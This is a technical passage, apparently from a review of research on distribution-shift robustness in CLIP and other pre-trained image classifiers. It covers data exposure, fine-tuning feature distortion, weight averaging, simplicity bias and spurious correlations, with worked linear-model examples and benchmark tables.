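| Ordinary fine-tuning on other kinds of image | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, a fine-tuning method that stays close to the original CLIP | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning that includes the tested kind of image | 91.0% | 75.8% |

The names of the two groups are misleading, because Teterwak and colleagues sorted the images by score, not by whether the training data contained anything like them. A high score could come from exposure or from successful generalisation, and the team says it makes no assumption about which. The score is also close to the quantity CLIP uses to choose a label, so it is not surprising that the score predicts accuracy.

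Low-scoring images are harder in other ways too. Even a model trained on the tested kind of image gets only 75.8% of them right. In many, the labelled object is small or its surroundings dominate the picture, as with a bed in a heavily decorated child's room.

TerraIncognita, a benchmark of wildlife-camera photographs, accounts for much of the remaining gap. Without it, CLIPood scores lower than the model trained on the tested kind of image by an average of 0.4 points on in-pretraining images and 7.6 points on out-of-pretraining images. These results suggest that fine-tuning on other kinds of image helps little with images the pre-trained model handled badly, but they can't show how much of its success on other images came from having seen similar ones in pre-training.

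### Distortions that are rare on the web

Another way to test the exposure explanation is to keep the training data fixed and make test images that the web is unlikely to contain. Li and colleagues did this with LAION-C, which applies six artificial distortions to photographs from 16 broad classes. One rebuilds the photograph from small pieces of other photographs, another redraws it in bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with patches cut from other images. The Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the difference between image collections, is about 70 between LAION-C and LAION. It is about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, an older test with blur, noise and similar distortions.

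A large CLIP model, pre-trained on LAION and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, classified 57.3% of these images correctly. The best human participant got 55.2%, and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet got 19.9%. The large CLIP model had probably never seen these distortions, so prior exposure to the test conditions is unlikely to be the whole explanation for its advantage.

But these models differ in size and design as well as in training data. A smaller CLIP model pre-trained on LAION scored 36.4%, little better than the 33.2% of EfficientNet-B3, which was trained only on ImageNet. A network pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes, scored 47.1%. The LAION-C results therefore show that some large models can handle very unusual images, but not that web data is the reason.

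High scores also don't always mean that a model has recognised the object. Li and colleagues think that when patches cover almost all of an image, some models use the bits of background that remain visible. This shortcut would work here because the original photographs have ordinary backgrounds.

Direct exposure still made a large difference. Fine-tuning the large CLIP model on about 336,000 images with the same six distortions raised its average accuracy from 57% to 88%.

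### What exposure leaves unexplained

Exposure to the general style accounts for most of CLIP's robustness on sketches and other renditions. This may also explain why Shi and colleagues found that CLIP's effective robustness mostly disappears after accounting for accuracy on LAION images. Across their ImageNet and LAION models, ImageNet accuracy alone predicted ImageNet-R accuracy poorly, with an R² of 0.22. Adding accuracy on held-out LAION images raised the R² to 0.98. LAION contains many renditions, so accuracy on its images probably partly measures how well a model recognises renditions.

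Exposure is a less complete explanation for robustness to shifts between one kind of photograph and another. Removing all renditions left CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet about the same, as expected, because the filter was designed to keep photographs, including any taken from unusual angles. The 2023 pruning study is more informative. It found no near duplicates of ObjectNet images in LAION, and the closest matches in LAION were about as similar to ObjectNet images as the closest matches in ImageNet were.

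Even so, a CLIP model trained on the 200 million LAION images scored 44.8% on ObjectNet, while a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet scored 36.6%. The ResNet-101 was far more accurate on ImageNet, at 77.2% against 62.1%. Removing the LAION images closest to ObjectNet lowered CLIP's ObjectNet score only to 42.8%.

CLIP could still have learned about odd angles and cluttered rooms from photographs of other objects, just as it seems to learn about sketching from sketches of other objects. Testing this would mean removing every photograph with an unusual viewpoint or setting from the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that this category is much harder to define than drawings.

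Exposure also doesn't explain how a network combines what it has learned. Seeing drawings of cats isn't always enough for a network to recognise a drawing of a dog, as the failure on doodles shows. A full explanation has to include how pre-training changes a network's features so that it can apply knowledge from one style to another.

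## Which shifts does pre-training help with, and what does fine-tuning undo?

Another of the five explanations is that pre-training gives later training a better starting point, which determines how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar inputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed this idea into the rule of thumb that pre-training helps a fine-tuned model handle inputs unlike anything in its fine-tuning data, but does not correct biases in that data.

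### In-support and out-of-support shifts

A shift is *in-support* if every input from the shifted distribution could reasonably have come from the task's training distribution, and *out-of-support* if some inputs could not have.

Suppose 90% of the cats in a training set are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If most cats in the test set are outdoors, the shift is in-support, because the training set has some outdoor cats. The shift can still cause errors, since a model that relied on the setting to tell cats from dogs will often be wrong. If all the training photographs were taken during the day and the test photographs were taken at night, the shift is out-of-support. A model trained from scratch may fail at night even though the lighting never predicted the label.

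Both terms, like "in-distribution", are relative to the task's own data, so sketches are out-of-support for ImageNet even if CLIP's pre-training data included millions of them.

### What training leaves unchanged

Cohen-Wang and colleagues derive their rule from logistic regression, a linear classifier that predicts y = +1 when the score w·x is positive and y = −1 when it is negative. Training minimises the loss

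L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y w·x))

where the sum runs over the training examples. The gradient of this loss is

∇L(w) = −Σ y x / (1 + exp(y w·x))

Each term is a multiple of a training input x, so every change gradient descent makes to the weights lies in the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all sums of multiples of those inputs. If the span doesn't fill the whole space, the initial weights can be split into a part inside the span and a part perpendicular to it. Training never changes the perpendicular part. That part also doesn't affect the score of any training input, so it can't influence how the rest of the weights change.

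Inside the span, the loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point if the step size is suitable. The final weights are therefore

ŵ = w* + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to the span)

where w* depends only on the training data. Pre-training acts only through the initial weights, so it can change predictions for inputs that lie partly outside the span but not for inputs inside it.

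An invented example with two coordinates shows both cases. The first coordinate is +1 for indoor photographs and −1 for outdoor ones. Three quarters of the indoor training photographs show cats (y = +1), and three quarters of the outdoor ones show dogs (y = −1). The second coordinate describes how an animal's eyes shine in the dark, and is +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. All the training photographs were taken during the day, so this coordinate is 0 in every one of them.

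The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of a cat indoors, 1/(1 + exp(−w₁)), is 3/4, which gives w₁ = ln 3, or about 1.10. Training changes pre-trained weights of (0.2, 2) to (1.10, 2), and random initial weights of (0.2, −0.1) to (1.10, −0.1).

| Test photograph | Input | Score with pre-training | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat outdoors at night | (−1, 1) | 0.90 (cat) | −1.20 (dog) |
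| Cat outdoors by day | (−1, 0) | −1.10 (dog) | −1.10 (dog) |

Pre-training corrects the nighttime error but not the daytime error, which comes from bias in the training data. Pre-training could also have done harm if it had produced a second weight of −2, because the model would then mistake even an indoor cat for a dog at night.

The theorem requires the loss to have a minimum, which rules out training data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, and their features change during training, so the theorem is only a guide to how they behave. It also doesn't explain where good initial weights come from. Pre-training data is one possible source, since a model that saw night photographs in pre-training could have learned the useful second weight from them.

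### Testing the rule on images

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 55 pre-trained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. They found that pre-training can help a lot on ImageNet Sketch but hardly at all on ImageNet-V2. None of the 55 had an effective robustness above 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2, even though the largest had a billion parameters and had learned from two billion image-text pairs.

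The two test sets differ in many ways, so the team also made four artificial shifts from ImageNet. They fine-tuned CLIP and another pre-trained network, AugReg, on each version of the training data.

| Training images | Test images | Type of shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have a colour tint specific to their class, the rest a random tint | Random tints | In-support | Close to zero |
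| 500 classes are common and 500 are rare | Frequencies reversed | In-support | Close to zero |
| No added tint | Random tints | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Upright | Upside down | Out-of-support | Substantial |

Pre-training helped with randomly tinted test images when tints were new to the model, but not when fine-tuning had taught it to associate tints with classes.

The pre-trained models did show some effective robustness when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that so few training images were randomly tinted that the shift was almost out-of-support, and that pre-training helped the models learn from those few examples. CLIP also kept some robustness to the misleading tints when it was fine-tuned very lightly, but it was then less accurate on both test sets.

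For natural shifts, the team trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from those in a shifted test set, and used its output to estimate how likely each test image was under the two distributions. An image counted as out-of-support if it was less than a fifth as likely under ImageNet's distribution as under the shifted one. On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, pre-trained models had much higher effective robustness on the out-of-support images, even after adjusting for difficulty. But only 162 of the 50,889 sketches and 588 of the 30,000 renditions counted as in-support.

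ImageNet-V2 fits the rule less well. By the same method, 8,080 of its 10,000 images were out-of-support, yet pre-training helped little with those either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these images may be harder without requiring much extrapolation. If so, a classifier's ability to tell two datasets apart is not enough to predict that pre-training will help.

### Removing the bias from the fine-tuning data

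If pre-training leaves biases in place, another method has to remove them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried combining pre-training with such a method on satellite images, fine-tuning on pictures from 2002 to 2012 and testing on pictures from 2016 and 2017. They scored each model on the region where it did worst. Pre-training and retraining the last layer with equal weight on each region both helped. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and using both gave the highest effective robustness.

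Another experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A model that learns to identify blond hair from these photographs can use gender as a shortcut and then fail on blond men. CLIP fine-tuned on the whole collection was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch.

The team then made a fine-tuning set of just 64 images, consisting of 32 photographs of women and an edited copy of each. The edits changed blond hair to brown or black and other hair to blond, so gender, age and hairstyle couldn't predict the label. CLIP fine-tuned on these images was accurate, and more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA. Models trained from scratch on such images were also robust, but much less accurate, even with many more examples.

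The 64 fine-tuning images included no men, yet the pre-trained model generalized to men better than models trained from scratch did. Fine-tuning data seems to need less variety when pre-training has already provided it, as long as the fine-tuning data is not biased.

### Biases from the pre-training data

Zero-shot CLIP avoids biases from fine-tuning data, but its pre-training data is also biased. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for such biases with a test set called CounterAnimal. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and kept 45 classes for which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each class, the "easy" group contains photographs with the background on which that model did best, and the "hard" group contains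 those with the background on which it did worst. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

Other CLIP models and ordinary ImageNet classifiers also did worse on the hard group. The table pairs CLIP models with ImageNet classifiers that had similar accuracy on the easy group.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% |
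| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 81.8% | 68.2% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp, filtered web data | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% |

In these pairs, the ImageNet classifiers score 1.6 to 4.7 points higher than CLIP on the hard group. CLIP doesn't have the large advantage here that it has on sketches and renditions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP, because a CLIP model's errors were used to choose the hard photographs, just as a ResNet's errors were used to choose the images in ImageNet-A.

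More pre-training data did little to reduce the drop between groups. For a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, going from 400 million to two billion LAION pairs reduced it only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Two datasets that were filtered more carefully reduced it to 16.1 and 14.4 points. Larger models also had smaller drops.

Wang and colleagues argue that CLIP's contrastive objective can't be expected to remove such biases. They analyse a simplified model with linear image and text networks, one core feature and one background feature. Suppose the background almost always matches the label in training. Suppose also that its signal is less noisy than the core feature's and at least 1 + σ²/2 times as strong, where σ² is the variance of the core feature's noise. The trained model then misclassifies about half or more of the images whose background points to the wrong label. The team also fine-tuned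 CLIP on images whose background colours usually matched their classes, and the contrastive objective made it no more robust than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Later work disputes how much of the drop on CounterAnimal comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested OCCAM, a method that separates objects from backgrounds before classifying them. The gap between groups stayed at around 10% for one strong CLIP model and 6% for another, with or without OCCAM, so backgrounds can't be the only cause. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drops mainly to changes in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species.

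An older test avoids some of these problems by placing the same birds on different backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. So CLIP relies on backgrounds, even if CounterAnimal overstates how much.

How CLIP compares with other models also depends on which biases the test contains. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, on a test that included 50 known artefacts of particular datasets. CLIP did worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane", and with images that contain text.

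Biases from pre-training can also survive fine-tuning and make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on a network pre-trained on ImageNet, which has a "tennis ball" class, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which does not. Adding tennis balls to images affected this network's predictions much more than those of a network trained only on CIFAR-10.

### Why fine-tuning damages useful features

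Fine-tuning can damage good features that a network learned in pre-training. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens in a two-layer linear network. The network computes v·Bx, where the matrix B turns the input x into features and the vector v, known as the *head*, turns the features into a prediction. Linear probing trains only v, while fine-tuning trains both v and B.

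As in logistic regression, the gradient changes B only along directions in the span of the training data, so an input x perpendicular to that span keeps its pre-trained features Bx. But fine-tuning also fits the head to the changed features of the training inputs, so the head may be wrong for inputs whose features didn't change. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pre-training has found the perfect feature, x₁ + x₂. Even if all the training inputs have x₂ = 0, a linear probe learns a head of 2, which gives the right answer for every input.

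Fine-tuning instead starts with the head v at 0 and increases both v and b, the feature's weight on x₁, until vb = 2. With very small steps, v² − b² stays at its initial value of −1, so training ends at v ≈ 1.25 and b ≈ 1.60. The feature's weight on x₂ is still 1, so the network computes about 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong everywhere else.

Kumar and colleagues proved that when the pre-trained features are perfect and the head starts at zero or at random, a fine-tuned model has some out-of-distribution error throughout training, while a linear probe has none. The proof assumes the training data is neither perfectly aligned with the features nor perpendicular to them.

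This suggests training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole network from there. In the example, the probe already fits the data, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten shifts, using CLIP and other pre-trained networks.

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
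| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On ImageNet-R, the linear probe scored 70.6% and fine-tuning scored 52.4%. Fine-tuning did better on only two of the ten shifts, ImageNet-V2 and a close copy of CIFAR-10, where the test data closely resemble the training data. It also did better than the linear probe when the pre-trained network had worse features. Both exceptions fit the theory, which assumes good features and a large shift.

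Stopping fine-tuning early did not solve the problem. Even when the team used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for the linear probe.

The direct evidence for distortion is more modest. On one animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The in-distribution features moved more, as predicted, but the out-of-distribution features clearly changed too. All images pass through the same layers of a deep network, so fine-tuning probably changes the features of all of them. Fine-tuning after a linear probe moved both sets of features far less, by 0.0011 and 0.0009.

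### Averaging the old and new weights

Another remedy is to fine-tune as usual and then move the weights part of the way back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call this method WiSE-FT. If θ₀ is the vector of the zero-shot model's weights and θ₁ that of the fine-tuned model's, the new weights are

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

for some α between 0 and 1. The table shows the accuracy of a large CLIP model on ImageNet and five shifted test sets.

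| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Fine-tuned | Averaged, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

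Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and lowered it on the other four shifts. The averaged model did better than both the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model on all six tests.

CLIP's linear probe differs from the zero-shot model only in its final classifier, which is fitted to ImageNet's labels instead of built from text. Its accuracy was 3.7 points lower than the zero-shot model's on renditions and 2.2 points lower on sketches, so some of CLIP's robustness must lie in the text-based classifier. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) likewise reports that CLIP's effective robustness to spurious features drops significantly after fitting a linear classifier on ImageNet. Fine-tuning the whole network lowered accuracy by another 4.0 points on average, which suggests that the features matter too.

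Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models works partly because they make different mistakes. When only the final classifier differs, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model more confident on ImageNet, so the averaged model's prediction tends to match the more reliable model's.

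This argument does not carry over directly to averaging every layer. Averaging all the weights of two networks trained separately from random weights gives accuracy no better than chance. Averaging a pre-trained model with its fine-tuned version seems to work because fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and stays in a region where models interpolated between the two also have low error. Wortsman and colleagues leave the exact reason open.

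Fine-tuning settings also affect robustness. Models fine-tuned with two different learning rates had ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their accuracies under shift differed by as much as 8 points, so ordinary test accuracy doesn't measure how much robustness fine-tuning has removed.

*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models fine-tuned on reasoning problems. Averaging early and late weights kept the accuracy of the later model while restoring some of the variety in its answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the averaging raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct.

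### Features that the fine-tuning task does not need

Fine-tuning may also suppress features that help little on the training data but would help under shift. Zhao, Zhang and Chen (2024), in *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization*, call these *silent features*, and call features that separate the training classes well *dominant features*. For example, colour may be enough to tell basketballs from tennis balls in photographs, but it is useless in black-and-white sketches, where surface markings matter more.

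In their model, both kinds of feature are Gaussian with noise σ. Let a be the strength of the dominant features after fine-tuning and b the strength of the silent ones. Under shift, the silent features become γ times as predictive. With two equally common classes, the best classifier for the training data has a test error of

Φ(−(a² + γb²) / (σ√(a² + b²)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take σ = 1 and a = 1. If fine-tuning removes the silent features entirely (b = 0), the error is 15.9%. If it keeps them at b = 0.5, the error is 5.9% when γ = 3 but 18.6% when γ = 0. Keeping silent features is therefore a gamble that pays off only if they stay predictive enough under shift.

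Zhao and colleagues tested the idea with two networks pre-trained on the same ImageNet images, one with class labels and the other with SwAV. SwAV is a self-supervised method that, they say, picks up more of the differences between images of the same class. After ordinary fine-tuning, the SwAV network averaged 62.8% on unfamiliar kinds of image across five benchmarks, and the label-trained network averaged 64.0%. Training a linear probe before fine-tuning raised the SwAV network's average to 64.9%, but the label-trained network's only to 64.1%.

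We would expect this pattern if ordinary fine-tuning was suppressing useful features that only the SwAV network had many of. But about 60% of the SwAV network's gain came from the wildlife photographs of TerraIncognita, where its scores also varied most between runs. The team used data from the test domains to choose training settings, and did not identify the suppressed features.

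## Does pre-training help by giving the model more features to draw on?

Fine-tuning can suppress a useful feature only if pre-training produced it. According to the third explanation, varied data helps mainly by producing such features. Training on a single task rewards a network only for features that reduce its errors on that task, and a few features are often enough. In the example of basketballs and tennis balls, adding black-and-white pictures to the training data would reward the network for learning surface markings as well as colour. A network with more features is more likely to have one that still works after a shift.

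### Why one task yields few features

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest predictive features and ignore more complex ones, even when those predict the label equally well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) demonstrated it with the MNIST-CIFAR dataset, in which each image combines a handwritten digit with a photograph. One class pairs a 0 with a car and the other pairs a 1 with a truck, so either half is enough to identify the class. The networks still separated the classes perfectly when Shah's team shuffled the photographs between test images, but performance fell to chance when they shuffled the digits. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra et al., 2023) defines the bias rigorously and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer.

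This can happen because each training example's contribution to the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks towards zero as the network classifies that example more confidently. Once the network can classify the examples confidently using one feature, little gradient remains for learning the others.

Suppose colour is a strong feature, x₁ = 3y, and shape a weaker one, x₂ = y. Training starts with both weights at zero, and every step moves them in the direction (3, 1). When they reach (1.5, 0.5), every training example has a score of 5 for the correct class, and its gradient is about 75 times smaller than at the start. Without colour, the weight on shape would have to reach 5 to give the same score, ten times its value with colour. On a black-and-white test image, where x₁ = 0, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 62%, whereas a classifier trained on shape alone would give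 it 99%.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, prove a version of this for very wide networks, whose outputs are nearly linear in their weights. Suppose two features with strengths s₁ > s₂ partly overlap in the training examples, and let z₂ be the trained network's response to the weaker one. Then

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

so making the strong feature stronger weakens the response to the other.

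They also trained a small network on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network used both coordinates. When the classes were shifted slightly so that a line could separate them, it used only the horizontal coordinate, and neither longer training nor the usual regularisers changed this. Varied pre-training data might prevent this reliance on one feature, because examples that the network can't classify correctly with the simplest feature continue to produce gradient for other features.

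### Joining separately trained networks

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, give a precise meaning to "redundant". Let C_P(Φ) be the lowest loss that a linear classifier can reach on distribution P with the set of features Φ. A new feature φ is redundant if

C_P(Φ ∪ {φ}) = C_P(Φ)

Training on a distribution P does not reward keeping a feature that is redundant under P, even though that feature may greatly reduce the loss under another distribution.

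Zhang and Bottou looked for such features by training several ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different random seeds and joining their representations into one vector. They then fitted linear probes on this vector for new tasks, including classifying photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist.

| Pre-trained network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
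| One wider ResNet-50 | 94 million | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained together | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s, trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |

The four separately trained networks did about as well as the wider network on ImageNet but scored nine points higher on iNaturalist, so they must have learned different features from the same images. Training the four together lost about half of that gain, apparently because the combined network relied mostly on one of them.

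Other experiments suggest that networks learn useful features during training and then lose them. Zhang and Bottou joined five snapshots from a single training run and used them to learn new classes from a few examples. Together, the snapshots did about as well as five separately trained networks, and much better than the best single snapshot. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also seems to remove features. It raised a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%, but lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-100 probe on the network's representation from 49.7% to 29.2%.

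Most of these tests are on new tasks, but joining networks also helped when the task stayed the same and the data shifted. On Camelyon17's slides from a new hospital, single networks averaged 66.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. Joining 20 networks raised the average to 76.5% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. Some of this gain may come from averaging out the errors of individual runs.

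The variety in these experiments comes only from random seeds. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) combined networks that differed more in their training, and found the largest gains when the networks had learned from different datasets. Different data therefore seems to produce different features, but this doesn't show that one network trained on all the data would learn all of those features.

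### Features lost during varied pre-training

In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue that pre-training often would not give the model more features to draw on. Once a network has features that carry enough information for its training task, it stops acquiring others, a problem they call *information saturation*.

Their counterexample has two features, φ₁ and φ₂. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) belong to the positive class, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) to the negative class. Each of four tasks leaves out a different point. If a positive point is missing, φ₁ alone separates the classes, and if a negative point is missing, φ₂ alone does. The pre-training data mixes all four tasks. No linear classifier can get all four points right, so the best one misclassifies the rarest and can separate the other three with a single feature. If the rarest point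 is (−1, 0), that feature is φ₁. A network that keeps only φ₁ can't solve the tasks that require φ₂, even with a new linear probe, although its pre-training data included those tasks.

The example assumes that the network keeps only the feature it uses and still makes errors on the mixture. Yang and colleagues accept that a network with no training errors on the mixture would learn every feature. The example proves that training on varied data doesn't guarantee that a network will learn every feature, but it doesn't prove that large models often lose important ones.

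A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 450,000 steps reached 33.7% accuracy on iNaturalist with a linear probe. Five ResNet-50s trained for 80,000 steps each and then joined reached 46.2%, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. The total amount of training was similar, but the joined networks gave the probe five times as many features.

Some methods can force networks to learn more features. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a series of networks on MNIST-CIFAR. After each round, Yunis found the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix and kept later networks from using them. The early networks relied entirely on the digits. Networks in later rounds had learned to use the photographs, since swapping the cars and trucks caused errors on more than 60% of images.

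The blocking method barely helped on a larger problem, where Yunis pre-trained on small ImageNet pictures and fitted probes on CIFAR-100. Ten networks with different seeds reached 29.8% accuracy, and ten trained with the blocking method reached 30.4%. Penalising each new network for having representations similar to those of earlier networks raised accuracy to 35.7%. A single wide network with more parameters than the ten combined reached 25.1%.

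Yunis then trained small language models on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Again, several small models together did better than one larger model, but none of the methods for increasing diversity worked clearly better than using different random seeds. The similarity penalty changed the models' internal representations but did not make their predictions differ much more.

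### How captions could preserve more features

The training objective may also affect which features a network keeps. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary supervised learning with CLIP-style training in linear models, under two simplified settings.

In one setting, the label y is +1 or −1, and each image has a core feature, such as a cow, and a background feature, such as grass. The core feature has mean y and variance σ², because cows vary in appearance. The background feature has mean a, also +1 or −1, and very little noise, because grass looks much the same everywhere. In training, a almost always equals y, but at test time it is random. A supervised classifier relies mainly on the less noisy background, so its test accuracy is at most two thirds overall and at most one third on images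 with a misleading background.

CLIP-style training has to match each image with its own caption and not with the captions of other cows. Grass doesn't help with that, but the details of each cow do. If captions describe every feature, the learned similarity between an image and a text weights each pair of features by their covariance in the training data. A prompt for class y′ describes only the core feature, so its score is approximately

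y′ × [(1 + σ²) × core + background]

When σ² = 1, this is y′ × (2 × core + background). On images with a matching background, the correct class's score has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, which gives an accuracy of Φ(1.5), or 93%. With a misleading background, the mean is 1 and the accuracy is Φ(0.5), or 69%. The average of the two accuracies is 81%, and no classifier could exceed 85%.

This advantage depends on how strong the background signal is. If it is s times as strong as the core signal, the mean score on images with a misleading background becomes 2 − s², which is negative once s exceeds about 1.41. The classifier then gets most of those images wrong. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' theorem that contrastive training fails on such images when the background is at least 1.5 times as strong.

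In the other setting, details in images of one class help a model learn about another class. Suppose every photograph labelled "tree" shows green leaves, but some wolf photographs have bare trees in the background. Those trees don't help a supervised classifier, because the photographs are labelled only "wolf". If the captions mention the trees, a model trained like CLIP can learn to separate trees from greenness.

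Xue and colleagues model this with m pairs of opposite classes. Each pair has a core feature of strength 1 and a background feature of strength α, which match in training but not in the test. Both features also appear in all the other classes, independently of each other and at a fraction β of their usual strength. With α = 10 and β = 1/3, supervised learning gets at most 60% of test images right. CLIP-style training gets all of them right if

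β²m > α²(1 + β)/(1 − β) − 1 + β²

For the same α and β, this requires m to exceed 1,792, which means more than 3,584 classes. Variety helps here because more classes provide more evidence that the two features are independent.

The benefit disappears if captions mention only the class. Xue and colleagues therefore dispute Fang and colleagues' view that captions contribute little to CLIP's robustness. In experiments on two captioned datasets, replacing captions with class labels reduced robustness, as did removing the contrast between images and captions of the same class. The CLIP-style models had higher effective robustness than supervised ones but lower accuracy on unshifted data, so the two did about equally well under shift.

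In both theoretical settings, the supervised and CLIP-style models have access to the same features and differ only in how they weight them. The theorems therefore support the claim that captions change which features a model uses more strongly than the claim that captions give it more features.

### Features that are present but unused

A network may also fail under shift despite having the features it needs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this with Waterbirds, an image dataset in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. They trained networks in the usual way, then froze all but the last layer and retrained it on a small set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. On the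 CelebA task of identifying blond hair, the same method raised accuracy on the worst group from 46.9% to 88.3%.

A network trained on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions to the correlation between bird type and background could still recognise birds. Its accuracy was only 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, but reached 94% when plain grey replaced the backgrounds. However, the network had been pre-trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied the bird features.

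Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images like those in MNIST-CIFAR, with the digit 0 or 1 as the spurious feature. When that digit always matched the label in training, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group, where the digit and label didn't match. A linear classifier fitted to their representations could still accurately identify the other half of the image if it showed clothes or another digit, but not if it showed a car or truck. When 1% of training images broke the correlation, cars and trucks became much easier to identify too. Yang and colleagues point out that some information was still missing, because the linear classifier reached 81% accuracy, compared with 90% for a network trained without the misleading correlation.

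*Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) likewise concludes that the final classifier limits out-of-distribution accuracy more than the features do. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) finds that ordinary training learns features about as good as those from methods designed to resist spurious correlations, but that the quality of the features depends strongly on the pre-training and the architecture. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) finds that, on medical data, models remain susceptible to spurious correlations even after the last layer is retrained.

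Some useful features are easier to use from layers before the last one. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear classifiers on representations from different depths of a frozen network. They trained the classifiers only on the original, biased data, but used shifted data to help choose the layer.

| Test | Classifier on the final representation | Classifier on the best earlier layer |
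|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA, worst group | 56.0% | 82.0% |

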